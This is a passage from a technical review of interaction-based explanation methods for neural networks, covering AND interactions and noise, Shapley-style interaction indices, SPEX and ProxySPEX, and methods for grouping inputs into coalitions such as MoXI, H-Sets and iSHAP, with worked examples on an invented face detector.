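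### Noise

The alternating sum is sensitive to small errors in the scores. An interaction of order $k$ combines $2^k$ scores, so if each is off by up to $\delta$ and the errors line up with the signs, the interaction can be off by as much as $2^k\delta$, or $1{,}024\,\delta$ for order ten. Independent errors partly cancel, but the typical error still grows by a factor of $2^{k/2}$, which is 32 for order ten. One bad score can also affect many interactions. With ten variables, the score of the fully masked input appears in all 1,024 AND sums, so a poor baseline value can affect them all.

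Lou and colleagues use "noise" to mean small fluctuations in the output that a short list of AND and OR interactions cannot capture well. These fluctuations are not random, since the networks give the same output each time for the same input. Lou and colleagues let each score move slightly during the optimisation and discard the movement as noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar correction and warns that high-order interactions are the most vulnerable. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) models the fluctuation as a small random term with a bell-shaped distribution.

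The correction is necessary, but its definition of noise is partly circular, because a small genuine effect that makes the description longer may also count as noise. The allowed movement also varies between papers. It is set as a share of the gap between the scores of the complete input and the fully masked one. Lou and colleagues allow 1 per cent of this gap, Zhang and colleagues allow 2 per cent of its average over all inputs, Cheng and colleagues' study of layers allows 4 per cent, and Li and Zhang suggest 5 per cent. In the face detector the gap is 8, so at 5 per cent each score can move by 0.4. The three-way interaction is computed from eight scores, so it could change by up to 3.2, more than half its size. At 1 per cent, it could change by at most 0.64.

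Cheng and colleagues found independent signs of this fragility. When they added small random changes to an input, the effects of low-order interactions stayed similar, but those of high-order interactions often varied widely. A claim that six or seven variables interact therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim that two do, starting with a second calculation at a different tolerance.

### Other interaction measures

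Several other measures start from the same scores and can be written in terms of AND interactions, but they count the contribution of larger groups differently. An investigator who uses the wrong one can wrongly conclude that a coalition exists.

The Shapley interaction index for a group is its own AND interaction plus a share of every larger group that contains it:

$$\text{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}.$$

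The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap both assign interactions only to groups up to a maximum size, or order, which the investigator chooses. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the AND interactions of groups smaller than the maximum. It divides the interaction of each group larger than the maximum evenly among the groups of exactly the maximum size inside that larger group. Faith-Shap fits the scores as closely as possible using only groups up to the maximum size. The fit gives the most weight to inputs with very few or very many visible variables and matches the scores of the complete and fully masked inputs exactly.

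For the invented face detector, with a maximum order of two where one is needed, they give:

| Group | AND interaction | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 3.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| N | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | −0.83 |
| M | 1 | 3.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| E, N | 0 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| E, M | 1 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 3.5 |
| N, M | 0 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| E, N, M | 5 | 5 | none | none |

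The three alternatives all give the eyes and nose a substantial interaction, although adding the nose to the eyes doesn't change the score unless the mouth is also visible. Faith-Shap assigns −0.83 to the nose, which has no effect of its own, because that value gives the best overall fit. These numbers are useful for predicting scores with a short formula, but they are poor evidence about which parts form a unit, because a pair's value can come from an interaction among three parts. With a maximum order of three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give exactly the AND interactions.

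The 2021 measure $B$ inherits effects in the same way. In terms of AND interactions,

$$B(A) = \sum_{T:\,|T \cap A| \ge 2} \frac{I(T)}{|T \setminus A| + 1},$$

which includes every interaction that involves at least two members of $A$. For a pair it equals the Shapley interaction index, so the eyes and nose have $B = 2.5$.

Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee proposed Integrated Hessians in 2020. The method adds up second derivatives of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the input, without masking any subsets. These derivatives measure how much the effect of changing one variable depends on another. The method needs far fewer network evaluations than an exact calculation over many variables, but it covers only pairs, so it cannot test a claim about eyes, nose and mouth together. It also needs a smooth network. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, so their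 second derivatives are zero within each piece, and for these Janizek and his colleagues substituted a smooth approximation.

### Searching long inputs with SPEX

A film review of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and more than eight trillion groups of five. Methods that list every group up to a given size stop being practical at around 20 variables, or a few dozen if they consider only pairs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing every group with their method *SPEX* (Spectral Explainer). They assume that only a few small groups matter and choose the masks so that they can identify these groups from the scores.

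SPEX describes the scores with parities instead of ANDs. The parity of a group is $+1$ when an even number of its members is visible and $-1$ when the number is odd. Any set of scores is a weighted sum of parities:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The weights $F(T)$ are Fourier coefficients, the equivalent for masks of the frequencies in a sound.

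Kang and colleagues prefer this description because it is less sensitive to noise. Each coefficient is an average of scores with some signs reversed, so if no score is off by more than $\delta$, no coefficient is either. By contrast, the three-way AND interaction in the face example could be off by $8\delta$. Some of the same researchers had earlier built a method that searches for AND interactions directly, but Kang and colleagues report that it fails in practice because it amplifies noise. Lou and colleagues list that earlier method as a way to reduce the computation needed to extract interactions, without mentioning this problem.

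The search runs as follows, with the settings that Kang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

1. Draw eight random masks and form all 256 combinations of them. In a combination, a variable is visible if an odd number of the chosen masks show it. Run the network on all 256.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to the 256 scores. This gives 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the coefficients of very many groups, and each group contributes to exactly one total. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
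3. Find out which group produced a large total. To do this, pick a set of variables, switch them in all 256 masks (visible becomes masked and the reverse), and run the network again. The group's contribution keeps its size, and its sign flips if the group contains an odd number of the switched variables.
4. Repeat with other sets of switched variables until the pattern of signs identifies the group. Switching one variable at a time would take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 variables. SPEX takes the sets from an error-correcting code of the kind that engineers use for noisy transmissions, and needs only 55 rounds. The decoder can also repair some wrong signs.
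5. Do all this for three independent draws of eight masks, so that a group that shares a total with another large one in one draw may have a total to itself in another.
6. Subtract each identified group from the totals that contain it. This can leave a different large coefficient by itself, and the search continues until the decoder finds no more groups.

For inputs of 974 to 1,992 variables, SPEX takes 43,008 network runs, which is a tiny fraction of the possible masks but a lot for a large model. For inputs of up to 14 variables, an exact calculation takes fewer runs. With 12 variables, for example, it needs 4,096 masks, while SPEX uses 21,504.

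The error correction is also weaker for larger groups. With the settings that Kang and colleagues chose, the basic decoder is certain to succeed if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It is therefore certain to recover a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a face with the two eyes counted separately has order four, so recovery is guaranteed with at most one. They use a refined decoder that accounts for how uncertain each sign is and can sometimes recover from more errors.

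### How accurate is SPEX?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by randomly masking each input 10,000 times and comparing the network's scores with the scores predicted from the identified groups. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. They compare SPEX with LIME, which ignores interactions.

| Task | Length of input | SPEX | LIME |
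|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions that need several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |

SPEX predicts better than LIME at every length, but on the question-answering tasks it leaves a third or more of the variation unexplained at these lengths. On medium-length questions, with 32 to 63 sentences, a method that fits all single sentences and pairs did slightly better than SPEX, reaching 0.59 compared with 0.57.

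A high $R^2$ is also weak evidence that a method has found the large coalitions. Random masking hides about half of the variables, so a coalition of five is fully visible in only about one masked input in 32, and a coalition of ten in about one in 1,024. A method could miss such a coalition and still predict nearly all the scores.

A more direct test uses human annotations, since people had marked the sentences needed to answer the multi-article questions. At every number of masks, the ten strongest interactions from SPEX matched the marked sentences better than those from two methods that list all groups of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences.

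Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a modified trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and a lever can divert it. In the modified version, the trolley is heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", and the researchers suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original problem. This is a plausible case of a memorised coalition in the exam sense, but the interaction shows only that the four words together push the model towards the wrong answer. To attribute that effect to the original problem, one would need to know what was in the training data or test the model on other puzzles with the same words.

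The choice of parities has a price when the real pattern is an AND. The conversion between the two descriptions is

$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

A single AND interaction of order $k$ becomes $2^k$ Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude. The three-way interaction of 5 in the face detector, taken by itself, becomes eight coefficients of magnitude 0.625, half of them negative. A ten-way interaction of the same strength would become 1,024 coefficients of magnitude about 0.005, too small for SPEX to detect. Converting back to AND interactions also multiplies errors in the coefficients by $2^{|S|}$ for a group $S$, which removes part of the protection against noise, though the protection remains effective for groups of two or three.

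### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by using the fact that when SPEX finds a large coefficient for a large group, the smaller groups inside it usually have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients from 20 film reviews and image captions and, for each group, measured what share of the groups formed by removing one member were also among the largest. The average share was consistently above 80 per cent.

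Their method replaces the specially designed masks with random ones and uses a second, simpler model:

1. Mask the input at random many times and record the network's scores.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to predict the score from the mask. This is a sum of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A decision tree predicts the score through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the word "never" is visible.
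3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients. The conversion is exact and needs no further network runs. At each split on a variable, the average of the two branches gives the coefficients of groups without that variable, and half their difference gives the coefficients of groups with it.
4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in two tasks to predict as well as the full set.
5. If it improves predictions on scores held back from the fit, re-estimate the remaining coefficients from the recorded scores.

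For a review of 256 words, Butler and colleagues used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. Total computing time fell less, to about a third for a small text model and a fifth for a larger model that matches images with captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. On average, ProxySPEX reproduced scores 15 to 25 per cent better than a method that ignores interactions.

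Each tree grows by choosing the most useful single split at every step, so it relies on a pattern's members also having some effect individually. Butler and colleagues confirmed this limitation with artificial functions that consisted only of parities of five variables, where no smaller group had any effect. The trees predicted these functions poorly.

The pattern behind the 80 per cent figure is real and makes the search faster, but it does not show that networks build large AND interactions out of smaller ones. In a Fourier description, a single AND interaction produces an equally large coefficient for every group of inputs within it. A network that responded only to eyes, nose and mouth together would therefore score 100 per cent on this test, even though none of the pairs had any effect of its own.

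To check a particular coalition in a long input, an investigator can use SPEX or ProxySPEX to pick out the ten or so variables in the strongest groups, then run an exact calculation on those variables to separate AND from OR interactions. The other variables remain in the input during the exact calculation, so it has the same limitation as the feature-block experiments.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to training images instead of parts of an input. They treated each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 as a variable, and masking an image meant leaving it out of training. They used existing results from 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the images, and the score was how clearly a network recognised one particular test image. Some of the interactions they found were between near-duplicate images that could replace one another, and others were between images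 from different classes that helped more together than separately. Unlike masking parts of the input, this kind of experiment can link a network's answer to specific training examples, but few researchers attempt it because retraining takes so much compute.

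## Grouping inputs into coalitions

In an exact calculation on ten input variables, each variable appears in 511 AND interactions of order two or more. To identify the coalitions in an input, an investigator has to reduce these overlapping interactions to a few groups, usually with a partition, which puts every variable in exactly one group. Three variables have five possible partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have more than 51 trillion, so the investigator needs a way to score partitions and a way to search through them.

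### Rewards and partitions

Zhang and colleagues (2021) started from $B$, the extra reward a set of variables gets when it acts as one player rather than as separate members. In the invented face detector, the whole face gets a reward of 8 and its parts get a total of 2 separately, so $B = 8 - 2 = 6$.

$B$ adds up all the interactions inside the set, so positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose that in another detector the two eyes are substitutes, with an interaction of −2, the nose and mouth reinforce each other, with an interaction of +2, and nothing else interacts. $B$ is then 0 for these four parts, the same as for four parts that don't interact at all.

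To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues divide the set $A$ into groups and add up the groups' rewards. Each group $C$ in a partition $\Omega$ joins the game as a single player while the rest of $A$ stays masked. The partition with the largest total keeps together variables that reinforce one another and separates variables that are substitutes. The partition with the smallest total does the reverse. Their metric $T$ is the difference between the two totals:

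$$T(A) = \max_{\Omega} \sum_{C \in \Omega} \phi(C) - \min_{\Omega} \sum_{C \in \Omega} \phi(C).$$

In the detector with interchangeable eyes, joining only the nose and mouth gives the largest total, 2 more than the sum of the separate rewards. Joining only the eyes gives the smallest total, 2 less than that sum. $T$ is therefore 4, although $B$ is 0.

The original face detector has these five partitions:

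| Partition | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Eyes, nose and mouth together | 8 |
| Eyes with mouth, nose alone | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Eyes with nose, mouth alone | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Nose with mouth, eyes alone | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| All three separate | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

The largest total is 8 and the smallest is 2, so $T = 6$. This equals $B$ because the detector has no negative interactions. Only one partition, the whole face, has the largest total, but three partitions tie for the smallest. Joining the eyes to the nose doesn't change the total while the mouth stays masked, so a search for the smallest total could return any of the three.

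Zhang and colleagues intended $T$ to measure the total strength of the interactions inside a set, ignoring their signs. For the face it does so exactly, since $1 + 5 = 6$, but it can underestimate the total when interactions overlap. Suppose the eyes have an interaction of +2 with the nose and +2 with the hair, while the nose and hair have one of −3. The total strength is 7, but $T$ is only 5, because no partition can join the eyes to both of the others without also joining the nose to the hair. The two highest-scoring partitions, eyes with nose and eyes with hair, are also tied, so the method does not determine which one to use.

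### Learning which neighbours belong together

Comparing every partition would take too long for all but short phrases, and each reward is itself an average over many masked sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed only groups of neighbouring words, citing earlier evidence that words in sequence interact much more than words that stand apart. In a run of $m$ words there are $m-1$ gaps between neighbours, and each gap either joins two words or separates them. This leaves $2^{m-1}$ partitions, or 512 for ten words. Their method does not list even these, but learns a probability for each gap:

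1. Give every gap a probability $p_i$ that the words on either side belong to the same coalition.
2. Draw partitions at random from these probabilities. With six words, the draw "join, join, split, split, join" makes one coalition of the first three words, leaves the fourth alone and pairs the last two.
3. Estimate the total reward of each drawn partition by running the network on randomly masked sentences, keeping or masking each coalition as a whole.
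4. For each gap, compare the average total when the gap joins its neighbours with the average when it separates them. Raise $p_i$ if joining gives the larger total and lower it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the probabilities settle. Then run the whole procedure again to find the smallest total, and subtract it from the largest to get $T$.

Each extra word in the sentence doubles the computation needed for an exact calculation, while the computation needed for this procedure grows only in proportion to the sentence's length.

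### Tests on functions with known groups

The true coalitions in a trained network are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on formulas. They built three datasets of 10,000 functions each, with inputs of 0 or 1. One contained sums of products, such as $x_1 + x_2 x_3 + x_4 x_5$, another AND and OR conditions, and the third sums of powers, such as $x_1^{x_2} + x_3^{x_4}$. They measured accuracy as the share of operations whose variables the method grouped correctly.

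| Method | Sums of products | AND and OR | Sums of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grouping | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Merge variables with a positive pairwise interaction | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Merge variables using an importance measure | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| 2021 partition method | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The method works on these functions, but the test was easy. Merging variables whenever two of them interact positively, according to a measure Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed in 2018, did almost as well (second row). The results therefore do not show that the new search finds groups that simpler methods miss.

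The scoring was also generous. For $x_2 x_3 + x_4 x_5$, Zhang and colleagues accepted either two pairs or one group of four as correct, because adding the two products creates no interaction between them. A method that merged all the variables would therefore also score 1.000 on the sums of products. Merging too much lowers the score only on the AND-OR functions, because their separate conditions are substitutes for one another.

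### Tests on text networks

Zhang and colleagues then trained five kinds of network (BERT, ELMo, an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer) on two tasks, judging whether a film review is favourable and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For each sentence, they picked a run of words at random and estimated its $T$.

For sentences of fewer than 12 words, they could compute $T$ exactly by listing every partition and every masked sentence. After 100 rounds of updates, the estimates were close to the exact values. To check stability, they repeated the estimate with different random draws and divided the average difference between runs by the average size of $T$. With more than 1,000 samples, this ratio was below 0.1 for every network on both tasks.

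These checks show that the estimate of $T$ is reliable, but they do not test whether repeated runs return the same coalitions. In the face detector, every run would give $T = 6$ even if the partition with the smallest total were different each time. A claim that certain words form a prototype feature depends on which coalitions are found, so a stable $T$ does little to support it.

In example sentences given to BERT, whole phrases such as "the male midlife crisis" usually formed one coalition. Lists such as "warm, funny, engaging" split at commas and conjunctions. In phrases with several modifiers, such as "a pretty unpleasant viewing experience", the adjectives and adverbs usually formed one coalition and the thing they described formed another. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these coalitions match the way people parse a sentence.

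The coalitions' resemblance to grammatical phrases is suggestive, but it comes partly from the contiguity rule. Every coalition has to be an unbroken run of words, and many short runs of English words are phrases or parts of phrases. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the coalition boundaries matched a grammatical analysis, or how the coalitions compared with random cuts or with those from an untrained network. Either comparison would show how much of the match comes from what BERT learned.

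They also looked for the coalitions behind BERT's mistakes. BERT classified one favourable review as unfavourable. The review describes "a similarly morose and humorless horror movie" that "is to be commended" for its approach to creepiness. In the partition with the largest total, "humorless horror movie" formed a coalition that pushed towards the wrong answer. In the partition with the smallest total, a coalition beginning with "is to be commended" pushed towards the right one. This reading holds only if the score is for the class BERT wrongly chose, but elsewhere the paper uses the score for the correct class.

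The explanation is plausible, but the researchers selected two different runs of words and found one coalition in each, so the method never compared the two coalitions within one search. A direct test would be to replace "humorless" with a neutral word and see whether BERT's answer changes. Zhang and colleagues showed such coalitions for only a few sentences and did not report such a test.

Finally, they measured how $T$ changes through BERT's layers. A layer produces a long vector, so they needed a single number for each masked sentence. If $f_N$ is the layer's vector for the complete sentence and $f_S$ its vector for the masked one, they used

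$$v(S) = \frac{\langle f_N, f_S \rangle}{\lVert f_N \rVert},$$

which is the length of the masked sentence's vector in the direction of the complete sentence's vector. $T$ increased with depth, and they inferred that BERT builds prototype features gradually.

There are two simpler explanations. Interactions can build up with depth even in an untrained network, because each layer mixes information from different words. $T$ also grows in proportion to the length of a layer's vectors, even when the pattern of interactions is the same. Cheng and colleagues' study of layers also counts against a gradual build-up, since the final interactions usually appeared well before the last layer.

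### Finding groups of image patches

Image patches have no natural order, so the search over gaps between neighbours does not carry over directly. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024), Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera proposed MoXI (Model eXplanation by Interactions), which builds a single group of patches one patch at a time. It has insertion and deletion versions.

Insertion starts with every patch masked. MoXI reveals each patch on its own and keeps the one that gives the network the highest confidence in the correct class. It then tries each remaining patch alongside those it has kept, adds the best, and repeats until the network classifies the image correctly. Deletion starts from the complete image and, at each step, removes the patch whose absence lowers the confidence most, until the network misclassifies the image. With 196 patches, a complete run evaluates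 at most $196 + 195 + \dots + 1 = 19{,}306$ masked images, compared with $2^{196}$ for exact Shapley values.

MoXI never computes an interaction explicitly, but its choices depend on interactions. If $f$ is the confidence and $S$ is the group so far, the next patch $b$ is the one with the largest value of

$$\underbrace{f(b) - f(\emptyset)}_{\text{effect of } b \text{ alone}} + \underbrace{f(S \cup b) - f(S) - f(b) + f(\emptyset)}_{\text{interaction of } b \text{ with } S}.$$

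A patch that repeats information already in the group has a negative interaction with it, so MoXI skips it. Sumiyasu and colleagues showed this with images of four handwritten digits, where the network had to sum the distinct digits. If an image has two sevens, the second doesn't change the sum. With two or three of the four digits visible, the network was more accurate when MoXI chose the digits than when they were chosen by their individual scores.

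Their main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. With only 4 per cent of each image visible, or about eight patches, the network classified 90 per cent of the images correctly when the patches were selected with MoXI. Accuracy was 25 per cent with the patches that had the highest Shapley values, and 4 per cent with attention rollout and 2 per cent with Grad-CAM, two common heat-map methods. Hiding the 10 per cent of patches ranked highest by MoXI's deletion version reduced accuracy to 16 per cent, compared with about 79 per cent for the two heat-map methods. Sumiyasu and colleagues reported similar results for two other networks.

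The comparison favours MoXI because it selects patches to raise the same score that the experiment measures. The results show that a few well-chosen patches can be enough for a correct answer, but not that the network relies on those patches as a unit when it processes the whole image.

The group also need not be a coalition in the 2021 sense. MoXI maximises a quantity that includes each patch's separate effect, so a patch with strong evidence of its own can join without interacting with the others. Insertion and deletion can return different groups for the same picture. Insertion often selected background along with the object, such as the sea around a duck, while deletion mostly selected the object itself. In one photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, deletion for the class "bull mastiff" first removed patches on the dog's face. This is close to the 2021 example, but one picture is not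 enough to show that dog faces act as units.

Adding one patch at a time can also miss a group whose members have no separate effect. If a detector responded only to the eyes, nose and mouth together, no single patch would stand out as the first choice. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extended the approach to networks that locate objects as well as name them. They found that some searches that added one patch at a time failed because they had too little information early on. Trying several patches together at each step helped. To limit computation, they combined only the 30 patches that looked best individually, so the search could still miss a group whose members have no separate effect.

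Their method did identify a planted group. They trained a detector on images, 70 per cent of which had a small square marker just outside the object's bounding box. For an aeroplane, their method highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker, while other methods highlighted only the marker or almost the whole box. In another case, it traced the misclassification of a dog as a bird to the sky behind the dog. Grouping methods can therefore help expose accidental patterns, provided the investigator does not assume that every group is a sensible feature.

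*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), by a different research group, compares MoXI with other methods, including Integrated Gradients, which scores pixels separately and ignores interactions. The group replaced the pixels that each method ranked highest with estimates based on their surroundings, and measured how far accuracy fell. MoXI did better than Integrated Gradients on three of four networks trained on ImageNet, but worse on three of four trained to recognise bird species. The exception on ImageNet was ResNet, where MoXI scored 0.19 and Integrated Gradients 0.23 (higher is better). The group's own method scored best in every case, but its interest in that result does not affect the comparison between the two older methods. Taking interactions into account helps MoXI on some tasks and networks but not on all.

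### Testing whether a group is a unit

Researchers can check how consistently the network treats a candidate group as a whole, whether the group came from one of these methods or from intuition. Zheng and colleagues do this by separating the interactions that contain the whole group from those that contain only part of it.

They extend the Shapley value to a coalition $S$ by giving it a share only of the interactions that contain all of $S$:

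$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr].$$

The members' Shapley values also include shares of interactions that contain only some of $S$. Zheng and colleagues prove that these partial interactions account for the whole difference:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi(i) - \varphi(S) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset,\; T \not\supseteq S} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\,\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T) + I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr].$$

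In the face detector, the coalition of eyes, nose and mouth has a score of 5, which is the size of their three-way interaction. Their Shapley values add up to 8. The other 3 comes from the separate effects of the eyes and the mouth and from the interaction between those two, none of which needs the nose. The reward $\phi(C)$ in the 2021 method would be 8, because it includes every effect of the group's members. If the network used the three parts only together, the score would equal the sum of the Shapley values.

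Zheng and colleagues turn this into three measures between 0 and 1, where a high value means that the group acts as a unit:

- $R(i)$ takes one member $i$ and compares the part of its Shapley value that comes from interactions with the whole group with the part that comes from interactions with only some of the group.
- $R'(i)$ makes the same comparison with absolute effects, so that positive and negative interactions cannot cancel.
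- $Q(S)$ applies the comparison to the whole group. It is the absolute strength credited to the group divided by the absolute strength credited to its members through all their interactions.

When the whole face is the coalition, $R$ is 1 for the nose, which has no effect without the other parts, and about 0.53 each for the eyes and the mouth. $Q$ is $5/8$, or about 0.63.

$Q$ is useful for rejecting a bad group but misleading for choosing between groups of different sizes. The eyes and nose as a pair have a $Q$ of 0.69, higher than that of the whole face, although the pair has no interaction of its own. Its $Q$ is high because the three-way interaction contains both parts. A single variable always has a $Q$ of 1, so choosing the highest $Q$ would produce no groups.

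$Q$ also depends on how the optimisation divides the score between AND and OR. For the eyes and mouth of the face detector, $Q$ is 0.68 in the description with separate effects and 1.00 in the one with an OR interaction, although the two descriptions are equally simple. It is therefore safer to compute $Q$ for several solutions of the optimisation before relying on it.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the measures on networks trained to reproduce 20 formulas with known interactions. They compared groups that always appeared whole in a formula's interactions, groups that appeared whole in some interactions and in part in others, and groups that appeared only in part.

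| Type of group | Average $R$ | Average $R'$ | Average $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always whole | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Sometimes whole | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Never whole | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The measures separate the three types clearly. But a pair from a three-way interaction counts as "always whole" by this definition, so the test did not check whether a group was complete.

There is less evidence from real networks. The film-review analysis covered ten hand-picked words per sentence. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in the language model LLaMA. "Rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", had a $Q$ of 0.425 in BERT-large. The intact phrase scored higher, as expected, but two phrases are too few to set a threshold between good and bad groups.

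The image experiments used two convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. Each picture was divided into 8 by 8 regions, and ten were selected by hand. Groups that covered a recognisable object, such as three regions over a horse's head, had high scores, and randomly chosen groups had low ones. However, the recognisable groups consisted of neighbouring regions, and a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels from its first layer onwards. A fairer control would use neighbouring regions that include parts of both the head and the background. If those scored as high as the head, the high scores would reflect how close the regions are to each other rather than the concept they cover.

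Zheng and colleagues also applied the coalition score to KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person. They had it play 40 moves against itself and asked professional players to choose ten stones, five of each colour, as the input variables. The score was the log odds of a win for White, adjusted for the number of stones of each colour left on the board. They took candidate coalitions from classical shapes that professionals recognise and from KataGo's strongest interactions.

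Five expert players then compared the coalitions with their own understanding of Go and found that only some matched. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar ones may be patterns KataGo learned from many more games than any person could study, and the players said they had learned something from them. This explanation is possible, but if agreement confirms the method and disagreement counts as new knowledge, the comparison cannot show that the method is wrong. To test whether an unfamiliar shape matters, one could play out many games from positions with and without it and compare the results.

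### Signs of an unreliable grouping

A grouping is unreliable if it changes between runs of the search with different random draws. In the 2021 method, each gap's probability rises or falls depending on the current probabilities of the other gaps, so two runs can settle on different partitions. An investigator can run the search 20 times, count how often each pair of variables ends up in the same coalition, and report only the pairs that are grouped together in nearly every run.

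The starting point also matters in H-Sets, which begins with one pixel and adds pixels that interact strongly with it, according to the second derivatives of the class score. It then repeats the process in other regions, producing five sets of up to 2,000 pixels each on ImageNet. When Mehrotra and colleagues started from random pixels instead of ones that already looked important, the faithfulness score for ResNet on ImageNet fell from 0.26 to 0.17, and its variation between runs rose from 0.02 to 0.05. For one network on bird photographs, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.50. These scores measure how well the sets explain the network, so they are only indirect evidence that the pixels in the sets changed.

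A second warning sign is a group whose shape follows from a rule the investigator imposed. The contiguity rule in the 2021 method prevents it from finding a coalition of non-adjacent words, such as the one SPEX found in the modified trolley problem. If the face parts came in the order eyes, nose, mouth, the method could not group the eyes and mouth without the nose. For images, H-Sets uses an automatic segmentation program to keep its sets inside the outline of an object, so it is unsurprising that the sets look like object parts.

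Removing the segmentation program from H-Sets left its faithfulness almost unchanged on three of four ImageNet networks and lowered it from 0.26 to 0.18 on the fourth, ResNet. On bird photographs, faithfulness fell for three of four networks. Segmentation thus often improves the explanation, but investigators who want to know whether a network has learned object parts should also look at the sets H-Sets finds without it.

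Fixing groups in advance also changes the credit for individual variables. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the Owen value, which divides the score among groups and then each group's share among its members. In the face detector, declaring the eyes and nose a group raises the mouth's credit from 3.17 to 4, although the detector has not changed. The fairer-looking division is therefore not evidence that the eyes and nose belong together.

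A third sign is that variables with purely additive effects end up in the same group. Joining them leaves the total reward unchanged, so the 2021 method may either join or separate them. Zhang and colleagues saw this in one of their formulas, where the probability for a gap between two added terms never settled. They rightly treated any answer there as correct for calculating $T$. But such a group is spurious when the goal is to identify prototype features, and the final partition does not distinguish it from a group of interacting variables.

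Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, avoid this problem with a method called iSHAP, which also has no contiguity rule. It looks for the partition that minimises

$$\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_{C \in \Omega} v(C)\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{C \in \Omega} \frac{|C|\,(|C|-1)}{2},$$

with scores measured so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The first term is the error from treating the groups as independent. The second is a penalty, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, for every pair of variables that share a group. Joining two additive variables leaves the error the same and increases the penalty, so the best partition keeps them apart.

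Before searching for groups, iSHAP measures the interaction of each pair of variables in many random contexts and uses a statistical test to check whether the average differs from zero. Variables can share a group only if they are linked by a chain of pairs that pass this test. On random formulas with known groups, Xu and colleagues recovered the groups more accurately than a method that lists all interactions, and accuracy fell when they left out the test. The exact search handled up to 32 variables within an hour, and a faster search that merges two groups at a time handled hundreds. Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on tabular data, not on image or text networks. The test can miss a pair that interacts positively in some contexts and negatively in others, because the average may be close to zero.

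The weight $\lambda$ affects which groups the method returns. In the face detector, keeping the face whole gives no error and a penalty of $3\lambda$, while splitting it into three separate parts gives an error of $(8-2)^2 = 36$ and no penalty. The method returns the whole face if $\lambda$ is below 12 and no groups if it is above 12. Doubling all the scores would quadruple that threshold, so an investigator should try a range of weights and report the range over which a coalition appears.

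Like the 2021 method, iSHAP allows each variable to belong to only one group, a limit that Xu and colleagues hope to remove. If a network's strongest interactions link the eyes to the nose and the eyes to the hair, reporting both interactions is more accurate than forcing the eyes into one coalition.

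## Checking that a few interactions explain the output

The interactions of an input always add up to the network's output, whether or not the network has learned anything. In the supplement to their paper on sparse concepts, Ren, Li and colleagues predicted the score of every masked version of a film review by adding up AND interactions. The average squared error was about $10^{-12}$, compared with 15.8 when they added up Shapley values. The remaining error comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and AND interactions would fit any other function just as well.

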